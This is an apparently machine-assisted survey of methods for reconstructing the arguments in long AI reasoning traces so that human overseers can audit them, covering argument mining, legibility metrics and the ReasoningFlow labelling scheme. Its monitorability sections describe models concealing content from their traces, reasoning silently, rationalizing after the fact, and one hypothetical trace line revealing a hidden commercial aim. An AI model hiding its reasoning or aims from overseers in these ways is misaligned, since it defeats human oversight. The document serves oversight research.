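# Reconstructing the Argument Inside Long Chains of Thought for Human Audit

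## Long chains of thought and what checking them requires

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text, called a chain of thought or trace, before it gives an answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the route these models take to an answer as "often fascinating and convoluted". People who oversee AI systems read traces to find mistakes and signs of bad intent. But a trace can run to thousands of words, and a person who has to approve the answer will rarely read them all with care.

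Argumentation theory studies how people support and attack claims. Argument mining aims to extract claims, premises and the links between them from ordinary text using software. With ideas from these two older fields, we may be able to shorten the audit by restating the trace as a small set of premises and conclusions for the auditor to check. Whether this can work depends on what traces are like and what the auditor wants to find out.

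A trace reads like rough working, with plans, false starts, checks on earlier calculations, corrections and much repetition, whereas an essayist usually knows the conclusion and arranges the reasons to lead there. Training partly explains the difference. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct final answers, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), so training does little to make traces tidy. Across the 12 openly available models they studied, average trace length ranged from 686 tokens (words or fragments of words) for Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. In the long-winded traces of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, between 16 and 31 per cent of sentences nearly duplicated an earlier one.

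### The argument inside a trace

Suppose a warehouse manager asks a model whether 900 boxes can leave by Friday evening if work starts on Thursday morning. The firm owns three lorries. Each takes 100 boxes a trip and makes two trips a day. A note from the depot, pasted at the bottom of the request, mentions that one lorry is in repair. Here is an invented trace, much shorter and cleaner than a real one:

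1. Thursday morning to Friday evening is two working days.
2. Three lorries, 100 boxes a trip, two trips a day each.
3. That gives 3 × 100 × 2 = 600 boxes a day.
4. Over two days, 1,200.
5. That is more than 900, so yes.
6. Let me check: 600 + 600 = 1,200, correct.
7. Wait, the depot's note says one lorry is in repair.
8. So two lorries: 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 a day.
9. Over two days, 800.
10. 800 is less than 900, so no, they can't all leave by Friday evening.

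An argument is a conclusion together with the premises that someone offers for it. A claim supports another when it gives a reason to accept it, and attacks another when it gives a reason to reject it. The argument that remains in this trace starts from three premises: there are two working days, each lorry moves 100 boxes a trip on two trips a day, and one lorry is in repair. The repair supports the claim that two lorries are available. That claim and the loading figures together support a figure of 400 boxes a day. This figure and the two working days support a total of 800, which is less than 900 and so supports the answer "no".

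The chain also contains an abandoned branch, which reasons that three lorries can carry 600 a day, or 1,200 in all, so the answer is yes. The news of the repair contradicts the premise that three lorries are running, so the later claims in that branch lose their support. The self-check in sentence 6 is also part of the abandoned branch. It is correct but doesn't support the final answer. An auditor still can't delete everything before "Wait", because the two working days and the loading figures first appear there and the final answer depends on both.

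The surviving argument is also incomplete. Concluding from "one lorry is in repair" that only two lorries will run on both days requires two more premises: the repair will last past Friday, and the firm cannot hire a replacement. Neither appears in the trace. Logicians call an argument that relies on an unstated premise an enthymeme. Here the missing premises decide the answer, because the shortfall is 100 boxes, exactly one trip. If the third lorry came back on Friday afternoon and made a single trip, all 900 boxes would leave. Someone reconstructing the argument could keep adding premises, such as that no driver makes a third trip and nobody overloads a lorry. There is no obvious place to stop, so two careful people will not always add the same ones.

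An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument for "no" is valid once someone writes in the missing premises. The abandoned argument for "yes" is also valid, because 900 boxes could leave if three lorries did run on both days, but it is unsound because that premise is false. An auditor who checked only the multiplication would accept both arguments.

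Most arguments outside mathematics are looser than this, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for them in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The claim is the conclusion, and the grounds are the facts behind it. The warrant is the rule that justifies moving from the grounds to the claim. In the lorry example, the rule is that a fleet can move no more boxes than the number of lorries times the boxes per load times the trips per lorry. Backing is what makes the warrant credible, such as depot records showing that two trips a day is the limit. The qualifier is a phrase, such as "as things stand", that shows how firmly the claim holds. The rebuttal is the set of conditions that would defeat the claim, which here are an early return from repair and a hired replacement. The argument's two unstated premises are that neither of these will happen.

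Douglas Walton, another philosopher, catalogued recurring patterns of everyday argument, which he called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. The model's reliance on the depot's note fits the scheme of argument from position to know, in which a claim is plausibly true because a source in a position to know asserts it. The critical questions are whether the source is in a position to know, whether it is reliable, and whether it actually made the claim. These questions are probably the most useful part of the catalogue for an auditor, since they turn a vague unease about a step into something to look up.

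### Support, cause and aim

An auditor may want to know whether the reasoning supports the answer. In the lorry example, a reader can settle this from the text and a few facts about the depot.

A trace can support an answer without having produced it. Suppose the manager's message had ended "I assume that's a no?", and the model had settled on "no" from the hint and then written the same ten sentences. They would support the answer equally well, but they would not be the reason for it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a trace can fail to reflect the model's computation. The model may write a justification for an answer it has already fixed. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words themselves do not reflect that computation. Or it may hide content in its choice and order of words.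 Researchers test for these failures indirectly, for instance by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that nobody can directly measure whether a trace reflects the model's computation, because nobody can yet fully interpret that computation as a process of reasoning.

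An overseer may also read a trace for an aim they would reject. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this use, watching for "the intent to misbehave", while accepting that some misbehaviour will slip through. Suppose the lorry trace also contained the sentence "If I say no, they will have to book the haulage company I want to promote." The arithmetic and the answer would still be right, but a reconstruction that keeps only what supports the answer would drop this sentence, which is the one an overseer worried about aims most needs to see.

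### Who gets to read the trace

All this assumes that the auditor has the trace. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public and read everything it writes, but outsiders mostly get only a summary from the leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Flash out of their study because those models' APIs return only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may already have dropped the false starts and smoothed over the gaps, so someone who reconstructs an argument from it is auditing the summary rather than the trace.

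Developers withhold raw traces because competitors could train models on them and because they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman accept both reasons, so they ask for raw access only for qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers. Their audit of public disclosures up to mid-October 2026 rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "partial" on outside access to traces and architecture details. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw traces from developers' internal models under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment.

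A model can do some or all of its reasoning in internal computation that never becomes text, leaving no written record of that reasoning for a person to check.

### Measuring whether a reader can follow

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a language model to score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage. Legibility is how well a person with the user's language skills can read and follow the reasoning without outside help. Coverage is how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains. A trace gets full marks for coverage if a person with the user's expertise could follow it to the same output without working out any non-trivial step alone.

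Their grading examples use a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, where the task is to find the longest side:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The same complete reasoning, in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |

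In Toulmin's terms the theorem is the warrant, so a trace that leaves it unstated loses one point of coverage. In a stranger example, the model correctly derives 5, rejects it, invokes a made-up "Newton's law of triangles", arrives at 2.92, and then answers 5 anyway. This trace gets full marks on both scores because the reasoning needed for the right answer is present and readable. That is defensible if the goal is to find out whether a monitor could see the necessary reasoning. But the perfect scores can mislead anyone rebuilding the argument, because they don't show that the trace ends by rejecting the answer the model gives.

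The team graded only correct answers to hard problems because they thought a trace for an easy problem may be an after-the-fact rationalization. Across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 per cent of the maximum and average coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 per cent. These scores are limited evidence that people can follow the traces. The team validated the grader on hand-made variants of one chemistry answer and a larger set of traces that they had deliberately scrambled or cut, which shows that it notices gross damage but not how well people cope with undamaged text. Which steps count as trivial also depends on how capable the grading model is, as the team acknowledges. The rubric also ignores length by design, so fifty pages of clear sentences can earn a 4 on both scores even if no one would have the patience to read them.

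Roytburg and colleagues replace the grader's opinion with a test. They cut a trace off partway, give the fragment to a much weaker model, and see whether the weaker model can finish the problem. They repeat this along the whole trace. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the average success rate:

$$\mathrm{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of cut-off points (2 per cent of the trace, 4 per cent, and so on up to 100), and $\mu_T(x)$ is how often the weaker models answer correctly after seeing the first $x$ per cent of a trace by model $T$. A companion score measures how evenly the points where the weaker models first answer correctly are spread along the trace, so a model that reveals the answer at the start scores lower.

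A weak model that goes along with the lorry trace would answer "yes" through the first six sentences and "no" from the seventh. It would be right at 16 of the 50 cut-off points, so the trace would score 0.32. The score is low because the correction, which is the best thing in the trace, comes late.

The team ran the test on 84,396 traces for competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most accurate answers of the 12 models (81 per cent) but came eleventh on transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first on transfer, and its traces were among the longest and most repetitive in the study. More accurate models tended to score somewhat lower on transfer (a correlation of −0.39). Higher transfer scores were also associated with better checking by weak monitors on mathematics and logic, but less so where the reasoning depended on facts.

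This result may not apply to people. The weaker models had about one and four billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and repetition that keeps such a model on track may only tire a human reader. Still, the result suggests that condensing a trace could remove steps that look like padding but that a less capable reader needs.

### Are traces staying readable?

The near-perfect legibility scores come from 2025 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, published newer evidence on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

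One of those properties is that models need to write things down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the AISI work, reports that in mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, so the length that makes traces harder to read also seems to make concealment harder.

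Developers report similar changes. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but judged its traces still legible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the change to several stages of development. Better pretraining and some architectural changes let models do more without writing it out, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring through traces to get harder as models grow more capable. The experts whom AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, released in May 2026, disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely in internal states, and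 so leave no text to reconstruct, will become dominant.

For now, chains of thought are generally more readable than they are complete, though there are exceptions. In one recent incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts from its agents' traces, presumably because it doubted that readers could follow the originals. The larger worry is that traces may leave out much of the reasoning. A model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics silently has no need to write out a simple sum, so a trace for that sum might play no part in reaching the answer. Reconstruction is most useful for problems that a model can't solve without writing, and those are likely to have the longest traces.

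## Argument mining on human-written text

Researchers developed argument mining on student essays, online debates, court judgments and medical abstracts. These texts are mostly tidier than chains of thought, so results on them probably overestimate how much argument mining can help an auditor.

### From sentences to links

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work. First, unit segmentation cuts the text into spans and marks the ones that belong to an argument. In the lorry trace, this should keep "the depot's note says one lorry is in repair" and drop "Let me check". Unit classification then gives each marked span a role. With the roles used for essays, which are major claim, claim and premise, the trace's final "no" would be the major claim and the two working days a premise. Next, relation detection decides whether two units are connected, and relation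 identification decides whether the connection is support or attack.

Some systems do the last two jobs at once. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, define a function that takes a source unit $c_s$, a target unit $c_t$ and the surrounding text $C_{s,t}$, and returns one of three labels:

$$\Phi(c_s, c_t, C_{s,t}) \in \{\text{Support}, \text{Attack}, \text{None}\}$$

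Each pair of units must be judged in both directions, because the repair supporting the claim about two lorries is a different link from the claim supporting the repair. A text with $n$ units has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs to judge, which is 90 for the ten sentences of the lorry trace and 39,800 for a trace with 200 steps. Baba and Chudziak compare only units in the same paragraph, because most links in persuasive essays are local. That shortcut would be risky in a trace. The total in sentence 9 of the lorry trace depends on the two working days in sentence 1, and in a real trace thousands of words may separate two such steps.

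### One passage through a full pipeline

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that chains these tasks together. The pipeline uses a series of prompts to a language model to turn ordinary text into an abstract argument graph, which keeps only the claims and the links between them.

The main example is about a teacher who will have to pass every student, because failing students would make them drop out and the college's board does not want to lose their fees. That might change if the college put academic merit first, but the director told a departmental meeting that financial balance is the absolute priority this semester.

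The model first lists the components of the argument. Two optional stages then merge components that repeat or complete each other and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. For this passage the result is, in slightly shortened form:

1. The teacher must pass all students.
2. Failing students would cause them to drop out.
3. The board does not want to lose these students' fees.
4. If academic merit came first, the situation would be different.
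5. Academic merit does not come first at this college.
6. The director said financial balance is the absolute priority this semester.

The English text of the passage mistakenly has the students "failing to drop out of the course", the opposite of what the argument needs. In component 2, the pipeline restored the intended meaning without marking the change. That is helpful in a textbook exercise, but in a trace the mistake could be the one the auditor is looking for.

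The model next picks the main conclusion, component 1. It looks for components that support or attack this conclusion, puts them in a queue, and repeats the search for each of them. Only components it has not yet visited can be candidates, which stops links from looping back. An optional stage then attaches any remaining components. If some of these support each other in a circle, the pipeline merges them into a single unit. This keeps the graph tidy but hides circular reasoning, which is a fault an auditor would want to see.

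The pipeline then sorts premises into linked ones, which support a conclusion only in combination, and convergent ones, which each support it independently. Components 2 and 3 are naturally read as linked, since the threat of students dropping out matters only if the board minds losing their fees. The model then adds unstated premises, in this case that the board will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's directives.

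Another stage separates rebuttals from undercuts. A rebuttal attacks a claim, whereas an undercut accepts the premise and attacks the step from it to the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet. "The lawn isn't wet" is a rebuttal, and "the sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut. In the teacher passage, component 4 reads most naturally as an undercut, because the board may well want the fees, but that wouldn't settle the matter at a college that put merit first. Component 5 answers this objection, and component 6 supports the answer.

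Finally, the pipeline builds a directed acyclic graph, in which every link has a direction and no path leads back to its start. It removes any direct link between two claims that a longer path already connects, and draws the diagram.

### How well the pipeline did

Pirozelli and colleagues ran the pipeline with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They first tested it on 42 short arguments from an argumentation textbook, averaging 332 characters each. The pipeline found the main conclusion in 92.5 per cent of cases. It identified components with an F1 of 0.76, and the team attributes many of the misses to sentences that the textbook splits and the pipeline merges. It got about 81 per cent of the directed links right, excluding arguments where fewer than two components matched the textbook's. Two raters also scored the graphs from 1 to 3 on qualities such as completeness and fidelity to the text,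 and every average was at least 2.85.

These are good results for very short texts, but the pipeline's failures are more informative for work on traces. It could not handle a conclusion that the writer left unstated, and its graphs varied considerably from run to run. The team suggests generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent. This is a dubious remedy for an audit, because the most coherent graph may be the one that hides a gap in the reasoning.

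The team then switched off every optional refinement except the stage that attaches leftovers, and tested the pipeline on two standard collections, AbstRCT (abstracts of medical trials) and AAEC (persuasive student essays). The table gives its F1 scores alongside those of a system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022.

| System | Abstracts: spans | Abstracts: links | Essays: spans | Essays: links |
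|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, finding its own components | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| Pipeline, starting from the correct components | – | 0.52 | – | 0.23 |
| Morio and colleagues, finding its own components | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The near-zero score for links in essays understates performance, because the test counts a span as correct only if it matches the human annotation exactly, and a link between two slightly misplaced spans scores nothing. An auditor would rarely care whether a node starts one word too early. When the team accepted spans with 80 per cent overlap, F1 stayed above 0.60 on both collections.

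The team concludes that finding components is the main bottleneck. The results on abstracts support this better than the results on essays. Even when given the correct components, the pipeline found links in essays less than half as well as the older system, which had to find its own. Essays are much longer than abstracts, and traces are often longer still. The pipeline scored higher than the older system on abstracts, but that comparison isn't fair because only the pipeline was given the correct components.

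### Language models on the separate tasks

ArgBench is broader, putting 33 existing datasets into one format with 46 tasks, 16 of them in mining. Most scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. GPT-4.1, now several generations old, came first among 11 models. Its best average was 0.60 on mining, 0.66 on judging an argument's perspective, 0.56 on classifying reasoning and 0.48 on judging quality. Segmentation was much harder, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.21 on web discussions. The best model that Ajjour and colleagues trained specifically for those texts scored 0.27, again under exact matching.

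Attack relations are especially hard to identify. Baba and Chudziak gave Gemini 2.5 models the correct units from student essays and asked only for the relations between them. In their best method, two copies of a model debated the uncertain pairs in front of a third. This method scored 0.63 on support, 0.70 on "none" and 0.43 on attack, though the attack score is uncertain because the test set had only 42 attacks. Attacks matter a lot in a reasoning trace, because a model is attacking its earlier reasoning when it writes "wait" and rejects it.

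One might expect a model to do better at these tasks if it reasons step by step first. The evidence is mixed:

- In Baba and Chudziak's test, step-by-step prompting raised macro F1 from 0.55 to 0.56 and slightly lowered the score on attacks.
- In ArgBench, it lifted GPT-4.1's mining average by less than 0.01, whereas putting four worked examples in the prompt lifted it by 0.06. Smaller models mostly gained more from step-by-step prompting.
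- On choosing which of two warrants fits an argument, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.87 to 0.55.

The last result probably understates what reasoning can do. Ajjour and colleagues capped step-by-step answers to classification tasks at 300 tokens and assigned a random label when they could not extract one. On the tasks about classifying reasoning, Qwen3-32B did not finish 78 per cent of the time.

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested newer models, up to GPT-5.2, on the simpler task of labelling a text as for or against a position. One of their two collections, the UKP corpus, covers eight disputed topics and has a third label for texts that contain no argument. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0 per cent of the time on UKP and 91.9 per cent on Args.me, which comes from debate websites and has only the two labels. Step-by-step prompting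 again had mixed effects, raising Llama-3.3-70B's score by about four points on UKP and lowering it by about four on Args.me.

On the three-label collection, models most often erred by treating neutral sentences as arguments. The team suspects that asking a model to look for arguments makes it more likely to label sentences as arguments. On the death penalty, 43 per cent of the errors by three leading models were neutral sentences labelled as opposition, perhaps because the models associate the topic with opposition.

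Sentences built around "but" or "although" caused the largest group of errors that the team traced to wording, about 6,900 cases. For example, one speaker professed strong support for the Second Amendment but wanted to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The model gave too much weight to the opening concession and missed the conclusion. Models also classified statistics as neutral information when the writer meant them as evidence (about 2,000 cases), and in about 430 cases they assigned an argument to the opposite side after failing to track what "this" or "that" referred to. All these features are common in traces. For instance, a system can't use the step "That gives 600 boxes a day" unless it can tell what "that" refers to.

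### How far people agree

These scores treat the human labels as correct, yet people often disagree about them. Annotators usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report a kappa of 0.6 for people who marked the structure of ordinary arguments, often with hundreds of possible links. If two people would agree on half the items by chance, a kappa of 0.6 means they agreed on 80 per cent. Labelling a single sentence as for, against or neither is easier, and Pietroń and colleagues report 0.723 for the collection they used.

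Gemechu and colleagues treat 0.6 as a ceiling on what we can expect of models. The ceiling is loose because kappa and F1 are different scales. A system could also match one annotator more closely than a second annotator does, but it might just be copying the first annotator's habits.

Some apparent model errors are also disputes about labels. An annotator on Pietroń's team rechecked 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's labels differed from the original ones. Of the 442, the annotator considered 205 borderline and agreed with the model's label on 87. The other 355 were still errors, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the gap.

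Two careful auditors could draw different graphs of the same trace, and a tool that displays one graph as *the* argument hides this possibility.

### Moving to a new collection

A tool for auditing traces would have to work on text unlike the essays and debates used to develop most of these methods. But in 2020, Cocarascu, Cabrio and colleagues observed in *A Dataset Independent Set of Baselines for Relation Prediction in Argument Mining* that no published method for predicting relations could easily be transferred from one dataset to another.

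Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, ran the largest test of how well argument-mining models work on collections they weren't trained on. They used four BERT-type models, which are small language models that researchers train for a specific labelling task. The models only had to tell sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't. Each model was trained on one of 17 collections and scored on all 17. The best scores on the training collection averaged 0.79. On other collections, 97 per cent of the best scores were below that average and 62 per cent were below 0.65. Guessing gets about 0.5 when the two labels are equally common.

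To see what the models had learned, the team deleted punctuation and function words, including "because" and "against". That removed about half of each sentence and most of what marks it as an argument. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". Average scores across collections barely changed for three of the four models, because they had mostly been recognising topics. The fourth model's average fell by 0.05. Its developers had pretrained it to recognise inference, and it also transferred best.

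One collection has the opposite problem. Its labels depend on a few markers such as "so", "if" and "but". Models trained on this collection scored up to 0.96 on it, while models trained on the other 16 scored no more than 0.57 on it.

These models were small, and a large model that works from a prompt hasn't been trained on one particular collection that it could overfit. But ArgBench found a similar drop when it trained larger models. Mistral-22B scored 0.27 at segmenting web discussions after training on them, and 0.17 after training on the other tasks, which included three other segmentation collections.

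A similar drop on traces would make a tool's score on essays weak evidence that its graph of a trace is correct. The auditor would get no warning, because a wrong graph looks as tidy as a correct one. A system that relies on topics has few cues in a page of arithmetic. For one that relies on "so" and "but", those words appear throughout a trace, in abandoned branches as well as in the surviving argument. Essay labels also don't cover plans and self-checks, so traces need their own labels, and a convincing test has to score systems on traces that people have labelled.

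### What each kind of error does to an audit

An extraction system can go wrong at each of the tasks, and the consequences for the auditor differ:

| Error | Example from the lorry trace | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The graph leaves out the depot's note | The claim that two lorries are available appears to have no basis |
| Role | The early "so yes" becomes the main conclusion | The auditor checks the abandoned argument |
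| Relation | The note has no attack on "three lorries" | Both branches seem to stand, with opposite answers |
| Direction | "Two lorries" supports "one is in repair" | The auditor looks for evidence in the wrong place |

Small segmentation errors are harmless, but omissions are serious because someone who reads only the graph can't see what is missing. If the system had dropped both the depot's note and everything after it, the auditor would see a valid argument for the wrong answer. Showing each node next to its original sentence, and keeping the unused sentences visible, would help with omissions and with most errors about a sentence's role.

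Invented links are worse than missing ones because they make an unsupported step look sound, and the auditor may not check it at all. A missing link only wastes some of the auditor's time on checking a sound step that looks unsupported. Baba and Chudziak warn that language models can confidently assert links that are not in the text, and they told their judging model to answer "none" when neither side of the debate had good grounds, which is the right default for auditing.

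None of these studies reports how often systems reverse a link. When a test scores ordered pairs separately, a reversal counts as two mistakes, a missed link in one direction and an invented link in the other, so the total score doesn't distinguish reversals from other errors. A reader can catch many reversals by putting "because" between the two claims. For example, "two lorries are available because one is in repair" makes sense, but "one is in repair because two lorries are available" doesn't.

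## Mapping every step of a trace: ReasoningFlow

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) designed a set of labels specifically for traces and tested it on traces they had labelled by hand. Their method draws a graph of the whole trace, including dead ends, instead of extracting only the argument.

The team found the schemes made for essays and news stories unsuitable for traces for two main reasons. Verification rarely appears in such well-organised texts, so the schemes have no label for it. Links in an essay also run backwards as well as forwards, because the writer often states a claim before defending it. A model produces a trace one word at a time and can draw only on what it has already written, much as people do in improvised speech. The team therefore allows links to run only from earlier steps to later ones.

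Essay schemes usually draw a tree, with premises leading up to one main claim. This shape also fits traces poorly, because one step can feed several later ones and the links often cross. Rhetorical Structure Theory, which linguists use to chart how clauses relate, forbids crossing links. The team found that following this rule would mean deleting about 42.6 per cent of the links in its graphs.

The forward-only rule has a drawback. If a model answers "no" and gives its reasons in the next few sentences, those reasons can't count as premises for the "no", although a reader would take them that way. This may still help an auditor, since an answer with no reasoning before it could have been fixed in advance.

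### The labels

A node is usually a sentence. Annotators split a sentence when its parts do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." The user's request counts as Context, and each node in the trace gets one of eight labels:

- **Planning** says what to do next.
- **Fact** brings in general knowledge, such as a law or a constant.
- **Reasoning** derives something new from earlier steps.
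- **Restatement** repeats the request or an earlier step.
- **Assumption** supposes something that may be false.
- **Example** gives an instance of a general idea.
- **Reflection** expresses approval, doubt or another judgement about an earlier step.
- **Conclusion** offers an answer to the user's question, whether or not it turns out to be the last one.

The 14 link labels fall into four groups:

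- **Reason:** *infer* runs from a premise to a result, and *execute* from a plan to the step that carries it out. *Restate*, *elaborate-fact* and *exemplify* connect a step to its repetition, its details or its example.
- **Plan:** *proceed* runs from whatever prompts a plan to the plan, *verify* from a step to the plan to check it, *decompose* from a plan to a smaller one, and *backtrack* from a plan to its replacement.
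- **Reflect:** *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain* run from a step to the model's comment on it.
- **Validate:** *support* runs from a step to a later one that reaches the same claim independently, and *attack* from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

Readers used to argument mining can misread two of these names. *Support* covers only independent confirmation, and the ordinary link from premise to conclusion is called *infer*. An *attack* arrow starts at the step being attacked, because every arrow must point forwards.

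*REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents an early version of the scheme, which has two rules for drawing links. The steps linked to a node must explain all its pronouns and symbols, so that a reader could judge the node from those steps alone. If the same content appears more than once, the annotator links to the appearance the text refers to, or to the earliest one if the text doesn't refer to any.

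Here is one reasonable labelling of the lorry trace. Its ten sentences become twelve nodes, because the self-check splits into three.

| Step | Node label | Links coming in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two working days | Reasoning | *infer* from the request |
| 2. Three lorries, 100 boxes, two trips | Restatement | *restate* from the request |
| 3. 600 a day | Reasoning | *infer* from 2 |
| 4. 1,200 over two days | Reasoning | *infer* from 1 and 3 |
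| 5. More than 900, so yes | Conclusion | *infer* from 4 and the request |
| 6a. "Let me check" | Planning | *verify* from 4 |
| 6b. 600 + 600 = 1,200 | Reasoning | *execute* from 6a, *infer* from 3, *support* from 4 |
| 6c. "correct" | Reflection | *positive* from 6b |
| 7. One lorry is in repair | Restatement | *restate* from the request, *attack* from 2 |
| 8. Two lorries, 400 a day | Reasoning | *infer* from 7 and the request, *attack* from 3 |
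| 9. 800 over two days | Reasoning | *infer* from 1 and 8, *attack* from 4 |
| 10. Less than 900, so no | Conclusion | *infer* from 9 and the request, *attack* from 5 |

The graph separates the two branches and shows where the second overturns the first. It also attaches the self-check to the abandoned total, so nobody would mistake it for a check on the final answer. But every node is a piece of the text, so the graph cannot represent the unstated premise that the repair will last past Friday.

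### Three automatic stages

The team automated the work in three stages, using language models to segment the trace, label the nodes and link them. When they asked a model to segment a whole trace at once, some nodes did not match the original text and others ran past 10,000 characters. So a simple rule first cuts the trace at paragraph breaks, then a model splits each paragraph further, and an alignment routine matches the pieces to the original.

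In the second stage, a model labels all the nodes together. It picks out the Conclusions in a separate pass because it sometimes found none when it used a single pass.

In the third stage, the model takes one node at a time, lists the smallest set of earlier nodes a reader would need to judge it, and labels each link. A trace with 200 nodes therefore needs 200 queries, rather than one for each of its 19,900 possible forward links. The prompt offers only the link labels that suit the node's type.

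The team applied ReasoningFlow to 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps. The traces came from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two models without reasoning training (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3). All five have public weights and are now old. Each model answered 30 competition problems from AIME 2024 and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and responded to 24 debatable statements on topics such as whether to prohibit flag burning. Labelling cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 a trace.

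The results may not carry over to today's leading models, whose raw traces outsiders mostly can't access. The team expects similar structures in other reasoning models because the graphs of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resembled each other far more closely than those of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did. This guess is reasonable for models of the same generation but weaker for newer ones that write out less of their reasoning.

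### How far people and models agree

Four of the authors labelled 31 traces by hand. Two people worked on each trace, and they compared results before discussing them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for luck:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

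| Comparison | Measure | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people working independently | alpha | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| Best model against people's labels | alpha | 0.820 | 0.677 |
| Best model against people's labels | F1 | 0.865 | 0.646 |
| Model against a person's edits of its own output | F1 | 0.909 | 0.869 |

An alpha of 0.919 for links is far above the kappa of 0.6 that Gemechu's team reported for the structure of ordinary arguments. Several conditions made agreement easier. The annotators had designed the scheme. One of them had already segmented every trace, so nobody could disagree about where a step began. All 31 traces came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, answering questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where it is usually clear which earlier number a calculation uses. The traces were also short, averaging fewer than 70 steps, whereas QwQ-32B averaged 456 on AIME problems.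 So people who know the scheme well can apply it consistently to short technical traces, but outsiders working on long traces might do much worse.

The best models (Gemini 3 Flash for nodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro for links) came close to the human standard on nodes but fell well short on links. The best link score, 0.646, may be slightly too high, because the models received the correct segmentation and the team had used disagreements over these same 31 traces to improve the guidelines and examples in the prompts. However, link scores depended heavily on the model, with GPT-5-mini lowest at 0.425, so current models would probably beat all of these.

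The 0.869 comes from a different kind of test, in which one person reviewed the automatic graphs of 30 traces and corrected the labels and links but not the segmentation. The team then scored the original graphs against the corrected ones, so any mistake the reviewer overlooked counted as correct. Missing links are especially easy to overlook because, unlike wrong links, they don't appear on the screen.

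People who edit a machine's output also tend to stay close to it. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who marked the grammar of sentences by correcting a parser's output. The corrected labels were of lower quality than labels made from scratch, and they made the parser look better than it was.

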